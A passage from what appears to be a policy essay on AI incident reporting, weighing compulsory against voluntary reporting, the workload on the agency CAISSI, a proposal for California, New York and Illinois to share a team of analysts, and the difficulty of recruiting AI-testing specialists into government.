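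Relying on voluntary sharing alone would cost less, but it would work worst for the failures that most embarrass a company. Compulsory reporting can also fail, because a company can satisfy the law with a short, uninformative statement. A government that can afford only one channel should probably start with compulsory reporting, because developers already have some reasons to warn one another and few to report themselves to the government.

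### Sharing out the work

Narayanan and colleagues warn that policymakers may overburden the few organisations that many proposals rely on, especially by adopting several proposals at once. Four of the five proposals they studied assume that the government has the talent and capacity for technical tasks, and four assume that outside auditors are available. CAISSI already tests American and foreign models and manages agreements with developers. An early draft of Obernolte and Trahan's legislation would also have given it the job of licensing the organisations that audit models. If the same staff must also read incident reports, a month with many reports could delay a test before an important release.

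Narayanan and colleagues suggest dividing responsibilities more evenly, encouraging partnerships and attracting new organisations to the field. The states could start with a partnership by sharing a team of analysts. If California, New York and Illinois each hired 7.5 analysts to read largely the same reports, they would need 22.5. A joint team of 7.5, with one additional official in each state, would need only 10.5. New York's law already exempts reports from the state's public-records law when its office passes them to other government bodies. With a joint team, the states would lose the benefit of separate opinions, so each could still examine the most serious cases itself.

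New organisations would need specialists, who are scarce. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that experts in testing AI can easily earn more in the private sector, and proposed bringing them into government for temporary "tours of duty". An analyst who has recently worked for a developer will understand its reports better than most civil servants, but may return to the industry after two years of reading about rival developers' failures. Requiring analysts to wait before returning would protect the companies that report, but make analysts even harder to recruit.
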